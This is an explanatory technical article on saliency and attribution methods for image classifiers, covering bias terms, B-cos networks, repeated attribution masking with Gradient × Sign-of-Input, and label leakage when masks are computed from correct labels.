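Other answers can be reasonable even when the methods agree. When b is positive, the example computes the larger of 2a and b. The methods give input a all the credit, yet without it the output would fall only from 4 to 3. The z⁺ rule still gives a different answer, (1, 3). All three methods also depend on the zero baseline, which Hesse and colleagues list as a limitation because features close to zero tend to get low scores. If the pipeline subtracts the average colour first, a mid-grey feather gets almost no credit, however much it helped.

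### Dimming the whole image

The scaling argument has a second consequence. Since ReLU(cs) = c·ReLU(s) for any positive c, the factor c passes through every layer:

f(cx) = c·f(x)

Dimming or brightening the whole image multiplies all the class scores by the same factor, so the predicted class never changes, although the softmax values do. For example, halving every pixel value turns scores of 2 and 0 into 1 and 0, which lowers the first class's softmax value from 0.88 to 0.73.

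Biases break this rule. In the original example, with its bias of −1, dimming the input to 30% lowers y from 3 to 0.3. A rival class with a constant score of 1 would therefore lose at full brightness but win on the dimmed input. As an image fades further, the scores approach f(0), which is the same for every image. Hesse and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs by smaller and smaller factors and found that the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image classifier, dropped sharply, while that of the bias-free version didn't change. They scaled the images after normalisation, so the pictures faded to a uniform colour instead of black.

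Removing bias terms matters for attribution masks because repeatedly multiplying an image by numbers between 0 and 1 makes it fainter. A bias-free network's predicted class depends only on the relative pattern that remains. A mask can still change that class because it dims some pixels more than others. When Lee and Chang put the biases back, accuracy after repeated masking collapsed. They attribute this to noise from the biases, but fading could produce the same result.

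### Are biases noise?

Lee and Chang's "no implicit bias" model has no layer biases and no mean parameters in batch normalisation. It uses only nonlinear functions, such as ReLU and max pooling, that add no constant of their own. They also state a condition for attribution methods. For a baseline e with f(e) = 0, the method must supply a matrix G, its version of the gradient, such that

f(x) = G·(x − e)

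When the baseline's output is zero, completeness means that the attributions sum to the network's output. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can meet this condition even in a network with biases, but they need such a baseline, and Lee and Chang call finding one a difficult problem. Gradient × Input generally meets the condition only in networks without biases.

The argument for removing biases starts from f(x) = Wx + d and the assumption that some image Δ satisfies WΔ = d. The network is then f(x) = W(x + Δ), which makes the biases look like an unwanted image added to the real one. In the original example, W = (2, 0) and d = −1, so Δ lowers a by 0.5.

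Δ depends on the image and isn't random, so calling it noise is misleading. If b is 0.5 instead of 3, the second unit is off and Δ can be zero. Because of its bias, that unit responds to b only when b exceeds 1. Without the bias, the unit also passes on weak signals. A negative bias can therefore help a network ignore faint background features, which is also the purpose of the masks.

Srinivas and Fleuret take the opposite view and treat biases as part of the function to be explained. Their derivation treats each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The network with these extra inputs has no biases left, so the earlier result applies:

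f(x) = Σ_i x_i·∂f/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j·∂f/∂b_j

In the original example, this gives 4 for a, 0 for b and −1 for the bias, a total of 3. Integrated Gradients gave (4, −1) for the same network, in effect assigning the bias to b. The decomposition also handles the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the gradient is zero, by assigning 0 to the input and the whole output of 1 to the first constant. Sarpong and Commey point out that these scores add up to f(x), whereas Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the output at the baseline. Adding 5 to a network's output would raise the first total by 5 and leave the second unchanged.

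In a convolutional network, each filter adds its bias at every position, so its bias scores form a map. FullGrad, Srinivas and Fleuret's saliency method, takes the absolute values of these maps and of the Gradient × Input map, rescales them and adds them, after which the total no longer equals the class score. In their ImageNet test, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than doing the same with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. *Bias Also Matters* (Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, 2019) instead passes each layer's bias back to its inputs, layer by layer, to recover both parts of Wx + d. Lee and Chang cite this work in support of the noise view, although Wang and colleagues argue that biases contribute to correct predictions.

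The accuracy figures show that networks trained without biases can do nearly as well as networks with them. The ImageNet figures below count a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Network and data | With biases | Without | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 79.2% | 78.5% | Hesse and colleagues |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 90.4% | 90.3% | Hesse and colleagues |
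| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 92.6% | 91.1% | Hesse and colleagues |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 91.5% | Lee and Chang |

Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, set the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers that had been trained with biases. Performance collapsed in the networks with batch normalisation, while only one of the others lost more than one percentage point. After further training, VGG-16 recovered fully and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99% of its performance. These results suggest that the task doesn't require biases but that many trained networks depend heavily on them, which makes it hard to describe the biases as noise.

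The same experiments also give FullGrad little support. Removing the biases from ResNet-50 made its signed attribution maps more accurate but didn't improve the best saliency maps, and scores for hidden units produced better maps than scores for biases. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that completeness isn't essential for a useful explanation. Hidden scores may change sign less often without biases, which could explain why the signed maps improved. A network with biases, unlike one without, can copy a value x below 5 by computing 5 − ReLU(5 − x). At x = 2, the hidden unit outputs 3 and contributes −3, although the copied value is positive.

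### Do biases explain the failed randomisation tests?

Lee and Chang also claim that Gradient × Input and other methods failed the tests that replace trained weights with random ones because the networks in those tests had biases. Their evidence comes from a different test, accuracy after masking, on which methods that meet their condition do better.

Theory contradicts the claim for Guided Backpropagation, whose map reconstructs the image even without biases. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove this for any class in a random convolutional network without biases, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. Roughly a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. The z⁺ rule also fails without biases, because removing them adds no negative entries to the matrices in Sixt and colleagues' proof.

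Gradient × Input keeps the image's outline because it multiplies by the input, and removing the biases doesn't change that. In Nie and colleagues' bias-free random network, the plain gradient looks like random noise, so the outline would survive there too. Integrated Gradients from zero gives the same scores as Gradient × Input in a bias-free network, so it must also keep the outline. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows the effect on a trained network, where the Gradient × Input maps of a handwritten 3 all show the digit clearly, whichever class they explain. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT maps responded to random weights when computed without the final multiplication. The plain gradient had also passed Adebayo and colleagues' test, on the kind of network that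 Lee and Chang blame.

Biases do cause one problem for maps based only on the input gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret consider the network w₁·ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁. Changing b₁ can shift the output by any amount without affecting the gradient, so these maps cannot detect the change. All such methods would fail a test that randomised only b₁. The published tests randomise weights, however, and the failures there have other causes.

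### Networks built around their explanation

A bias-free ReLU network has an exact summary, Wx, but a picture of W usually looks like noise. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, change the units so that training makes W easier to read. An ordinary unit computes wᵀx. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and computes

|cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) · ŵᵀx

where cos(x, ŵ) measures how closely the weights point in the same direction as the input. Take x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and B = 2. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point exactly the same way and give an output of 5. Weights of (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6, so the unit outputs 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 instead of 3. A unit can produce a large output only if its weights resemble its input, so training for high class scores pushes the weights towards patterns in the images.

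For a fixed image the cosine factor is a number, so each layer is again a matrix and the whole network computes f(x) = W(x)x. To keep this form, Böhle and colleagues remove batch normalisation and ReLUs when they convert standard networks. They report similar accuracy on ImageNet and better scores than other explanation methods on their tests. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) extends the design to image generators, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends it to networks that process graphs.

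The summary W(x)x is exact, but it isn't the only exact way to divide the score among the inputs. For x = (3, 4) and weights of (1, 0), it assigns 1.8 to the first input and 0 to the second, even though the second input lowered the output from 3 to 1.8 by turning x away from the weights. W(x) is no longer the gradient here, because the cosine also changes with the input. Gradient × Input assigns about 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. The B-cos explanation therefore leaves out how each input affects the output by changing the cosine.

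The input encoding can also reintroduce a constant. Böhle and colleagues encode each pixel as [r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b], partly so that the network doesn't favour bright regions. Since r + (1 − r) is always 1, the first layer can obtain a constant by adding the two channels, and dimming the original photograph no longer scales the whole input.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that a B-cos network doesn't compute its prediction from its explanation. The matrix W(x) appears only when someone multiplies the layers together. They want a network to produce the explanation first and then derive the prediction from it in one simple step. Their networks, called PiNets, compute a coefficient π_i(x) for each pixel, multiply it by the pixel and add up the results:

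y = a + Σ_i π_i(x)·x_i

This design allows biases in the part that computes the coefficients. The final sum stays exact because only the constant a remains outside it.

Lobet and Chiaromonte tested PiNets on artificial images of squares, circles and triangles, where the task was to detect whether a triangle was present. When the decoder (the part that produces the coefficients) was built to preserve the layout of the image, the maps highlighted the triangles. Further training techniques brought the maps roughly level with Grad-CAM after tuning. With a poorly chosen decoder, the networks still classified accurately, but their maps looked random. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers multiplied the images by these random-looking maps and classified them again. They conclude that the first part of the network had already computed the answer and passed it to the final sum through coefficients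 that didn't show where the triangles were.

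## Masking an input repeatedly with its own attributions

Lobet and Chiaromonte multiplied images by their attribution maps and classified them again to check the maps. Lee and Chang built a method on that step to see how much it could improve a trained network's accuracy without retraining. They masked each image up to 19 times, computing new attributions in each round from what remained of the image.

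### One round of masking

The procedure needs a trained network f, an image x and a target class k. Every round has the same steps:

1. Compute an attribution A for each number in the current image, using the score of class k.
2. Rescale the attributions to run from 0 to 1, separately for the red, green and blue channels: m = (A − min A) / (max A − min A).
3. Multiply the current image by m and use the result in the next round.

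After I rounds, the network receives x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂ ⊙ … ⊙ m_I. No mask value is above 1, so each round can weaken input features further but can't restore them.

One round of masking usually weakens a feature with zero attribution without removing it. The round removes the feature completely only if its channel has no negative attributions. In the earlier example with attributions of −1, 0 and 3, the middle feature keeps a quarter of its strength. If its mask value stayed the same in every round, about 0.1% would remain after five rounds, so the removal comes mostly from repetition.

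Lee and Chang centre each colour channel on its average and divide by a standard deviation, so a faded pixel loses contrast rather than going dark. A black pixel has a red value of about −1.9, and a mask value of 0.5 moves it halfway to the average, which makes it dark grey. A pixel that already has the average colour does not change, whatever its mask value.

Rescaling each channel separately can change a pixel's colour, because the mask may keep the red value and remove the green one. It also stretches every channel to the same range, so the strongest blue attribution gets a mask value of 1 even if all the blue attributions are a hundred times smaller than the red ones.

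### Gradient × Sign-of-Input

Any attribution method that works for a chosen class can supply the scores in the first step. Lee and Chang compare five existing methods with one of their own, Gradient × Sign-of-Input:

A_i = sign(x_i) · ∂f_k/∂x_i

The sign is 1 for numbers above the average, −1 for those below it and 0 for those equal to it. The result is the rate at which the score for class k would change if the number moved further from the average. It is positive where more contrast would raise the score and negative where more contrast would lower it.

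Lee and Chang say they use only the sign of the input because the gradient already has the input's physical dimension, so multiplying by the input value makes the attributions nonlinear. The point about dimensions is doubtful, since a gradient measures change in the score per unit of input. In practice, Gradient × Input favours pixels with strong contrast, while the new score is the same for a faint pixel and a strong one if they have the same gradient and sign.

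A linear classifier with two classes and three inputs shows how the procedure works:

A = 2x + y, B = y + 2z

For the input (1, 1, 1.5), the scores are A = 3 and B = 4. Suppose we make the mask for B and treat the three inputs as one channel. The gradient of B is (0, 1, 2) and no input is negative, so the attributions are also (0, 1, 2), and rescaling gives a mask of (0, 0.5, 1). Because B is linear, its gradient is constant, so the second round produces the same mask.

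| | Input (x, y, z) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before masking | (1, 1, 1.5) | 3 | 4 |
| After one round | (0, 0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| After two rounds | (0, 0.25, 1.5) | 0.25 | 3.25 |

The score of B falls in both rounds because the mask fades y, which counts towards B. The score of A falls much faster, so B wins more clearly, with its score rising from 1.33 times that of A to 13 times. Most of this change comes from removing x, which doesn't affect the score of B but matters to the decision because it was the main evidence for A. A mask made for one class therefore removes evidence for rival classes as well as features that are irrelevant to all of them.

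The new scores in the example also don't satisfy completeness, because they add up to 3 and B is 4. Lee and Chang's "no implicit bias" condition applies to the gradient, which their method doesn't modify, not to the sum of the scores.

With Gradient × Input, the attributions in the first round are (0, 1, 3), so masking reduces y to a third of its value. This lowers y's attribution, so the second round reduces it to a ninth of what remained, or about 0.04. Each round removes a larger fraction of y than the one before. With Gradient × Sign-of-Input, y loses half its value each round.

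### What a round adds to the image

We can also write the mask in a way that separates fading from selection. Within one channel, let r be the range max A − min A, and let p = −min A / r, which is the mask value of a feature with zero attribution. Then m = p + A/r, and a round of Gradient × Sign-of-Input turns the image into

x ⊙ m = p·x + |x| ⊙ g / r

where g is the gradient of the target class. The first part is a faded copy of the image. The second is the gradient itself, weighted by how far each number is from the average. For three inputs equal to 1 with gradients of −1, 0 and 3, the faded copy is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and the added part is (−0.25, 0, 0.75), which together make (0, 0.25, 1).

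Lee and Chang don't describe masking as fading the image and adding a gradient, but this follows from their formulas. In a bias-free network, fading the whole image evenly doesn't change the predicted class. If the three channels fade by about the same factor, any change in the prediction must come from the added gradient. Adding the gradient raises the score of class k as long as the network behaves like the linear function that the gradient describes. Accuracy can therefore rise after masking even if the image contained no irrelevant features.

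With Gradient × Input, the second part becomes x² ⊙ g / r. Before any change in r, an entry of x that has shrunk to a tenth of its original size therefore has its share of the gradient reduced to a hundredth, instead of a tenth.

### Masked input accuracy

Lee and Chang measure success with masked input accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly after masking. For N images x_n with correct labels t_n, it is

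Q = (1/N) · Σ_n 1[argmax_c f_c(x_n ⊙ m₁ ⊙ … ⊙ m_I) = t_n]

where the bracket counts 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it isn't. The target class k for the masks is t_n, so every test image gets masks made for its correct label. Someone with an unlabelled photograph couldn't make these masks. The percentages below are therefore not the accuracy of a classifier that anyone could use on new images.

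Lee and Chang interpret Q as measuring how much information about the label remains after the backward pass from the class score to the pixels. If accuracy drops below its starting value, they conclude that the attributions have lost some of that information and the mask has removed the wrong parts of the input.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The main experiments use VGG16 without biases on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. Two of the five existing methods need a baseline, which Lee and Chang set to zero. Besides the methods described earlier, they test a form of Gradient × Input that discards negative gradients. The table shows masked input accuracy on CIFAR-10.

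| Rounds | Gradient × Sign-of-Input | Gradient × Input | Guided Backpropagation | Positive gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| 1 | 94.1% | 90.2% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 96.3% | 69.8% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 93.9% | 39.1% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 87.0% | 13.7% | 28.7% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 63.6% | 10.9% | 19.0% |
| 19 | 99.8% | 51.9% | 10.9% | 18.3% |

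The unmasked network misclassifies about 850 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. After seven rounds with the new score, it misclassifies about 20, and accuracy then stays between 99.8% and 99.9%. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients stay within half a percentage point of Gradient × Input throughout, as expected from the theory for bias-free networks.

Masking repeatedly with Gradient × Input helps at first and then does harm. Lee and Chang don't explain the decline, but it may follow from the formulas. Once a pixel has faded, its Gradient × Input attribution is close to zero whether the pixel helps or hurts the class. The mask then treats nearly all faded pixels alike and concentrates the remaining image on a few strong ones. Gradient × Sign-of-Input doesn't depend on the size of the input value, so it still separates helpful pixels from harmful ones, however faint they are.

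Guided Backpropagation produces masks that look more like the photographed object, but accuracy falls to 10.9%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Lee and Chang observe that the object disappears from the image as the rounds continue. This fits the randomisation tests, in which Guided Backpropagation maps reproduced the outlines of the image and depended little on what the network had learned about the classes. Such a mask does not particularly favour the target class, and multiplying by it repeatedly gradually erases the image.

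On CIFAR-100, the first round with the new score lowers accuracy from 69.8% to 66.2%. The second raises it to 75.9%, and it peaks at 90.2% after 12 rounds. With Gradient × Input, accuracy never exceeds its starting value. It is 57.5% after the first round and 64.1% after the second, then falls to 18.9% by the tenth. A 100-class problem has many more incorrect classes, some of which share features with the correct one, which may be why masking helps less.

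### Shallower networks do better

Lee and Chang also applied the new score to four shallower networks, made by removing convolutional layers. All of them are bias-free and trained on CIFAR-10.

| Layers | No mask | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Nine rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83.3% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| 9 | 89.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 90.9% | 97.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
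| 13 | 91.4% | 96.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 91.5% | 94.1% | 98.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

After one round of masking, the networks' accuracy ranking is the exact reverse of their ranking on unmasked images. The seven-layer network, which makes about twice as many errors as the deepest one without masking, becomes the most accurate. Lee and Chang say that information about the label is harder to recover from a deep network's attributions, and that repeating the mask overcomes this difficulty.

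Put another way, the gradient describes a ReLU network exactly only until a unit switches on or off. One round of masking changes the image considerably, and a deeper network has more layers in which units can switch, so a shallow network's gradient is likely to predict the scores after masking better than a deep network's. Under either explanation, masked input accuracy depends on how easily a mask can steer the network's output, which differs from how well the network recognises objects. A network that misclassifies one photograph in six is unlikely to identify irrelevant pixels reliably.

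### Training new networks on masked images

A mask might work only for the network that produced it. To test this, Lee and Chang masked all the CIFAR-10 training and test images with the new score. They trained other networks from scratch on the masked training images and tested them on the masked test images. They call the network that makes the masks the teacher and the newly trained networks the students. The teachers were the seven-layer network and the 16-layer network. They used the 16-layer network twice, once with a few rounds of masking and once with ten.

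The students were the five bias-free networks and two larger WideResNets with biases. Their accuracy ranges from 83.3% to 95.1% on ordinary images and from 99.1% to 100% on masked images. Every student is more accurate with ten rounds of masks from the 16-layer teacher than with a few. Lee and Chang conclude that masked images are easy for any network to classify, and that masking makes a complicated architecture unnecessary.

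The experiment shows that other architectures can learn something from the masked images that predicts the label almost perfectly, but it doesn't show what that is. The masks for the test images also use the correct labels, so a student could succeed by learning the patterns that the masks leave behind.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran a comparable experiment without the correct labels. They removed pixels one at a time, as in the search for sufficient input subsets, until only 5% of each CIFAR-10 image remained. They used the network's predicted class as the target so that the masks would not add information about the true class of misclassified images. Masking slightly lowered the accuracy of their VGG16, from 93.7% on the full images to 93.3% on the masked ones. Networks of the same design trained from scratch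 on the masked images reached 92.6%.

The same study shows why retraining is a weak test of generality. One ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of its own 5% images correctly. On those images, a second ResNet-18, trained on the same full images from a different random start, was only 25.8% accurate, and a VGG16 was 27.5% accurate. Yet new networks that Carter and colleagues trained on such images performed well for every pair of architectures. Lee and Chang trained all their students on masked images, so their results don't show whether a network trained on ordinary photographs would classify another network's masked images accurately.

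Masked images that are "easy to understand" for a network can be hard for people to identify. In Carter and colleagues' study, four participants identified only 19% of images reduced to 5% of their pixels, whereas human accuracy on full images was about 94% in earlier work. The remaining pixels were real statistical evidence about the label, but often not evidence a person would call relevant.

### Why restoring the biases ruins the result

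Lee and Chang argue that masking improves accuracy only in networks without biases. To support this they put back the biases in the layers, those in batch normalisation, or both, and repeated the experiment with VGG16 on CIFAR-10. These are the results with Gradient × Sign-of-Input:

| Biases in the network | No mask | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Five rounds | Nine rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
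| None | 91.5% | 94.1% | 98.2% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Layers only | 92.0% | 92.2% | 91.4% | 75.8% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Batch normalisation only | 92.9% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 71.4% | 25.5% | 11.5% |
| Both | 92.6% | 78.1% | 80.0% | 66.5% | 22.0% | 10.5% |

The networks with biases are slightly more accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy falls close to chance after nine rounds of masking. Gradient × Input does about as badly, ending at 14.7% accuracy with both kinds of bias. The largest gain for any network with biases is 0.2 percentage points, after one round with layer biases only.

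Lee and Chang argue that the collapse comes from noise that biases add to the input. The gradient does not account for this noise, so the attributions carry it into the mask, and every later round uses the faulty mask.

Another possible explanation is that repeated masking simply reduces the image's contrast until the biases dominate the class scores. This is an inference from how the procedure works, and nobody seems to have tested it. Suppose that most attributions are near zero and that the largest positive and negative ones are about equal in size. A typical mask value is then about one half, so a typical pixel keeps 25% of its contrast after two rounds, about 3% after five and 0.2% after nine. Fading all pixels equally doesn't change a bias-free network's prediction, but a network with biases would end up giving every photograph the same label.

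Some details of the results fit this account well. With layer biases only, the first two rounds barely lower accuracy, which then drops by more than 75 percentage points over the next three. Noise in the attributions would be present from the first round, whereas a loss of contrast builds up. The final accuracy of 10.0% is also what a network would score by always predicting the same class, because CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common.

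In the contrast experiment by Hesse and colleagues, fading alone made an ordinary AlexNet less accurate, which is consistent with this. They also compared attributions for a photograph of a reflex camera at full contrast and at 30%. The pattern stayed the same in the bias-free network but changed visibly in the ordinary one. Fading could therefore harm a network with biases both by changing its prediction and by degrading the next mask.

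The evidence doesn't rule out Lee and Chang's explanation. Batch-normalisation biases lower accuracy by about 17 percentage points in the first round, when the image should still have much of its contrast. These biases could be large enough for a moderate loss of contrast to matter, or they could make the first mask worse. Accuracy near 10% doesn't prove fading either, since Guided Backpropagation reached 10.9% in a network with no biases.

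A simple experiment, which Lee and Chang don't report, could help separate the two explanations. After each round, one could multiply the masked image by a constant that restores its original overall contrast, then give it to the network with biases. Accuracy should largely recover if fading is the cause, but not improve much if noise has made the masks select the wrong pixels.

### Tests of the same score elsewhere

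Lee and Chang posted their paper in February 2021 and have not revised it, and no replication of its results appears to have been published. The closest experiment is from the same month, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021). It ranks pixels by the same score, the sign of the input times the gradient, but computes it for the predicted label. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli then make two copies of the dataset, one with only the highest-ranked pixels and one with only the lowest-ranked, and train a new network on each. If the score identifies useful pixels, the network trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

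For a small network trained on pictures of clothing, the score did no better than a random ranking. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it did better than the absolute gradient when fewer than half the pixels remained. It worked better still in networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. These results are far less striking than an accuracy of 99.8%, but the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Shah and colleagues applied hard masks in a single round, used the predicted label, and retrained the network.

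Shah and colleagues also found a reason gradients may fail to filter out irrelevant features. They built images from two blocks, one containing a handwritten digit that determined the label and the other a meaningless patch, with the digit at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for this effect, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the useful feature appears in other images. Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and a method that covers up small patches all had the same problem. In photographs, where an object can appear almost anywhere, an attribution mask could keep a piece of background only because the object appears there in other images.

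A score with a similar name comes from the "SIGNed explanations" method that Gumpfer, Prim and colleagues published in 2023. The PyPI package *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations* includes it as Gradient × SIGN, for images and time series. The package produces heatmaps for people to look at, so it doesn't test whether masking the input with such scores improves a network's accuracy.

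### Other ways of repeating a mask

Carter, Jain and colleagues' method for larger images, Batched Gradient SIS, is close to a hard-mask version of Lee and Chang's procedure. In each round it computes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the mask, removes a batch of the least useful pixels and starts again with the reduced image. When the mask multiplies the input, this gradient is the same as Gradient × Input, apart from its sign and the sum over colour channels. Each pixel is either removed completely or keeps its original colour, which avoids the gradual loss of contrast. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed on average only 9% of an image to stay at least 90% confident, but the sufficient pixels were often at the image's borders. In one picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table behind it.

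Multiplying masks together can only narrow the selection. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) instead uses repetition to find other parts of the image that might also explain the decision. It trains a small network to generate a mask, adds up all the masks so far and limits the total to values between 0 and 1. It then retrains the small network from scratch, with a penalty for overlap between the new mask and that total. If a network can recognise a mallard by either its bill or its feet, this procedure could find both, whereas repeated multiplication might fade one of them.

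More recent methods recompute the mask while something else is changing. *MaskDiME* (2026) creates counterfactual images, which show how a photograph would have to change for a classifier to predict a different class. It uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many steps. At each step, the method calculates the gradient of the classification loss, averages its absolute value over the colour channels and selects the pixels with the largest values. These pixels form a mask that controls where the image may change. Because each mask comes from the current gradient, a pixel left out at one step can return at the next, which is impossible when successive masks are multiplied together.

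*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, scoring internal representations and weights instead of pixels. It learns a soft mask by gradient steps, and its appendix shows that this amounts to recalculating Gradient × Input as the mask changes. With the simplest optimiser, the first step is a reweighted form of Integrated Gradients. The resulting scores don't satisfy completeness.

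## When the mask is computed from the correct label

An attribution mask needs a target class, and Lee and Chang always use the correct one, for test images as well as training images. This suggests another explanation for the rise in accuracy:

1. The mask for each test image comes from the score of its correct class.
2. The masked image therefore depends on the label as well as on the photograph.
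3. An image that depends on the label can reveal it, even if the original photograph did not.
4. A network can therefore be more accurate on masked images than on full ones even if masking has removed no clutter.

The argument shows only that the gain could come from the label. It applies equally to the newly trained students.

All of the gain comes from images the network initially misclassifies. For the others, the predicted class is already correct, so anyone could make the same masks without the label. Seven rounds cut VGG16's errors on CIFAR-10 from about 850 to about 20, so the network must have switched to the correct label on at least about 830 images. Masking may have uncovered the right object in these images or pushed the network towards whichever class the mask was for.

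### A classifier that follows the label

The linear classifier from the previous section shows how strong that push can be. Its scores are A = 2x + y and B = y + 2z, and it assigns the input (1, 1, 1.5) to B. A mask for B strengthens that decision. A mask for A uses the gradient (2, 1, 0), rescaled to (1, 0.5, 0).

| Mask | Input after one round | Score of A | Score of B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
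| None | (1, 1, 1.5) | 3 | 4 | B |
| For B | (0, 0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 3.5 | B |
| For A | (1, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 | A |

If the correct label is A, masked input accuracy counts the last row as a corrected error. But the mask corrected the error by deleting z, the main evidence for B, and it would have deleted z even if A had been the wrong label.

This happens for every input in which x and z are positive and y isn't negative. A mask for A removes z and a mask for B removes x, so the classifier always chooses the class the mask was computed for. If someone labelled such inputs by tossing a coin, no classifier could expect to get more than half of them right from the inputs alone, but one round of masking, with masks computed from the correct labels, would raise this classifier's accuracy to 100%.

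A deep network may not follow the label so reliably. Its gradient changes as units switch on and off, and a photograph of a frog may contain little that a mask could turn into evidence for a truck. We can only find out how often the network follows a wrong label by experiment.

### Label leakage

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, study the same problem in explanations that show only the highest-scoring features. They call an attribution method class-dependent if its scores for an input can change with the class it explains, and class-independent if it gives each input a single set of scores. Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are class-dependent, as are LIME and SHAP, which score features by removing groups of them. Gradient × Sign-of-Input also fits the definition.

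Label leakage occurs when a class-dependent method, given the correct label, selects features that predict that label better than the full input does. Jethani and colleagues measure prediction by average log-likelihood, the mean logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. They prove their first lemma, that leakage is possible, with an example. One feature, x₁, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the other, x₂, is always 0.5. The label is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2 and otherwise 0. The method selects x₁ if its value favours the correct label, and x₂ if it doesn't.

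Suppose x₁ is 0.1 and the label is 1. Given both features, this label has a probability of 0.3. The method therefore hides x₁, and x₂ alone gives a probability of 0.5. If x₁ is 0.9 instead, the method shows it, and the probability is 0.7, the same as with both features. The method never lowers the probability of the correct label by hiding a feature, and sometimes raises it. With both features, the best possible classifier is right 62.5% of the time. A classifier that sees only the feature the method shows, and guesses at random when that feature is x₂, is right about 81% of the time.

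Jethani and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which a patient's discharge summary contains the words "pt denies chest pain" and the full text implies a 55% chance of readmission. If an explanation for the class "readmitted" omits "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%. The omitted word was evidence against the class, like z in the linear example.

The second lemma is that no class-independent method, meaning one that selects features using the input alone, can leak the label on average. Selecting features and then classifying them is one way to classify the full input, so the best classifier of the full input must do at least as well as any classifier of the selected features. The formal proof uses the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing an input cannot add information about the label.

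This limit applies to the best possible classifier, and real networks fall short of it. Lee and Chang's VGG16 is 91.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, while one of their WideResNets reaches 95.1% on the same photographs, so they contain information that VGG16 doesn't use. A mask made without the label could still help VGG16 by removing features that lead to errors. An accuracy of 99.8% doesn't prove leakage either, because the photographs may contain enough information about their labels to reach it.

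A mask computed without the label can still convey information through its choice of features, so the visible features aren't guaranteed to be the evidence for the prediction. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) call this encoding and distinguish it from leakage in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*.

### Using the predicted class

A simple way to avoid leakage is to compute the mask for the class the network predicts. The network computes this class from the input, so the procedure becomes class-independent and the second lemma applies.

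The third lemma is that the mask can still make the predicted class look too likely. The proof again uses two independent features, x₁ and x₂, which equal 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 and are otherwise 0. Of the three classes, class 1 is certain if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and otherwise has a probability of 0.5, with the other two classes sharing the rest. The best prediction is therefore always class 1. The method shows x₁ if it equals 1, and otherwise shows x₂.

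| x₁, x₂ | How often | Feature shown | Probability of class 1, both features | Probability of class 1, shown feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | x₁ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 40% | x₁ | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 10% | x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 10% | x₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the first and last rows, the explanation makes class 1 look more certain than it is. The probabilities in the last column average 0.74, although class 1 occurs only 70% of the time. They are too high because they account for the shown feature but not for the rule that selected it.

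This could matter to a clinician who reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. Jethani and colleagues imagine a model that estimates a patient's risk of death at 52%. An explanation for "death" may leave out notes that suggest the patient will survive, including some that would have affected the patient's care.

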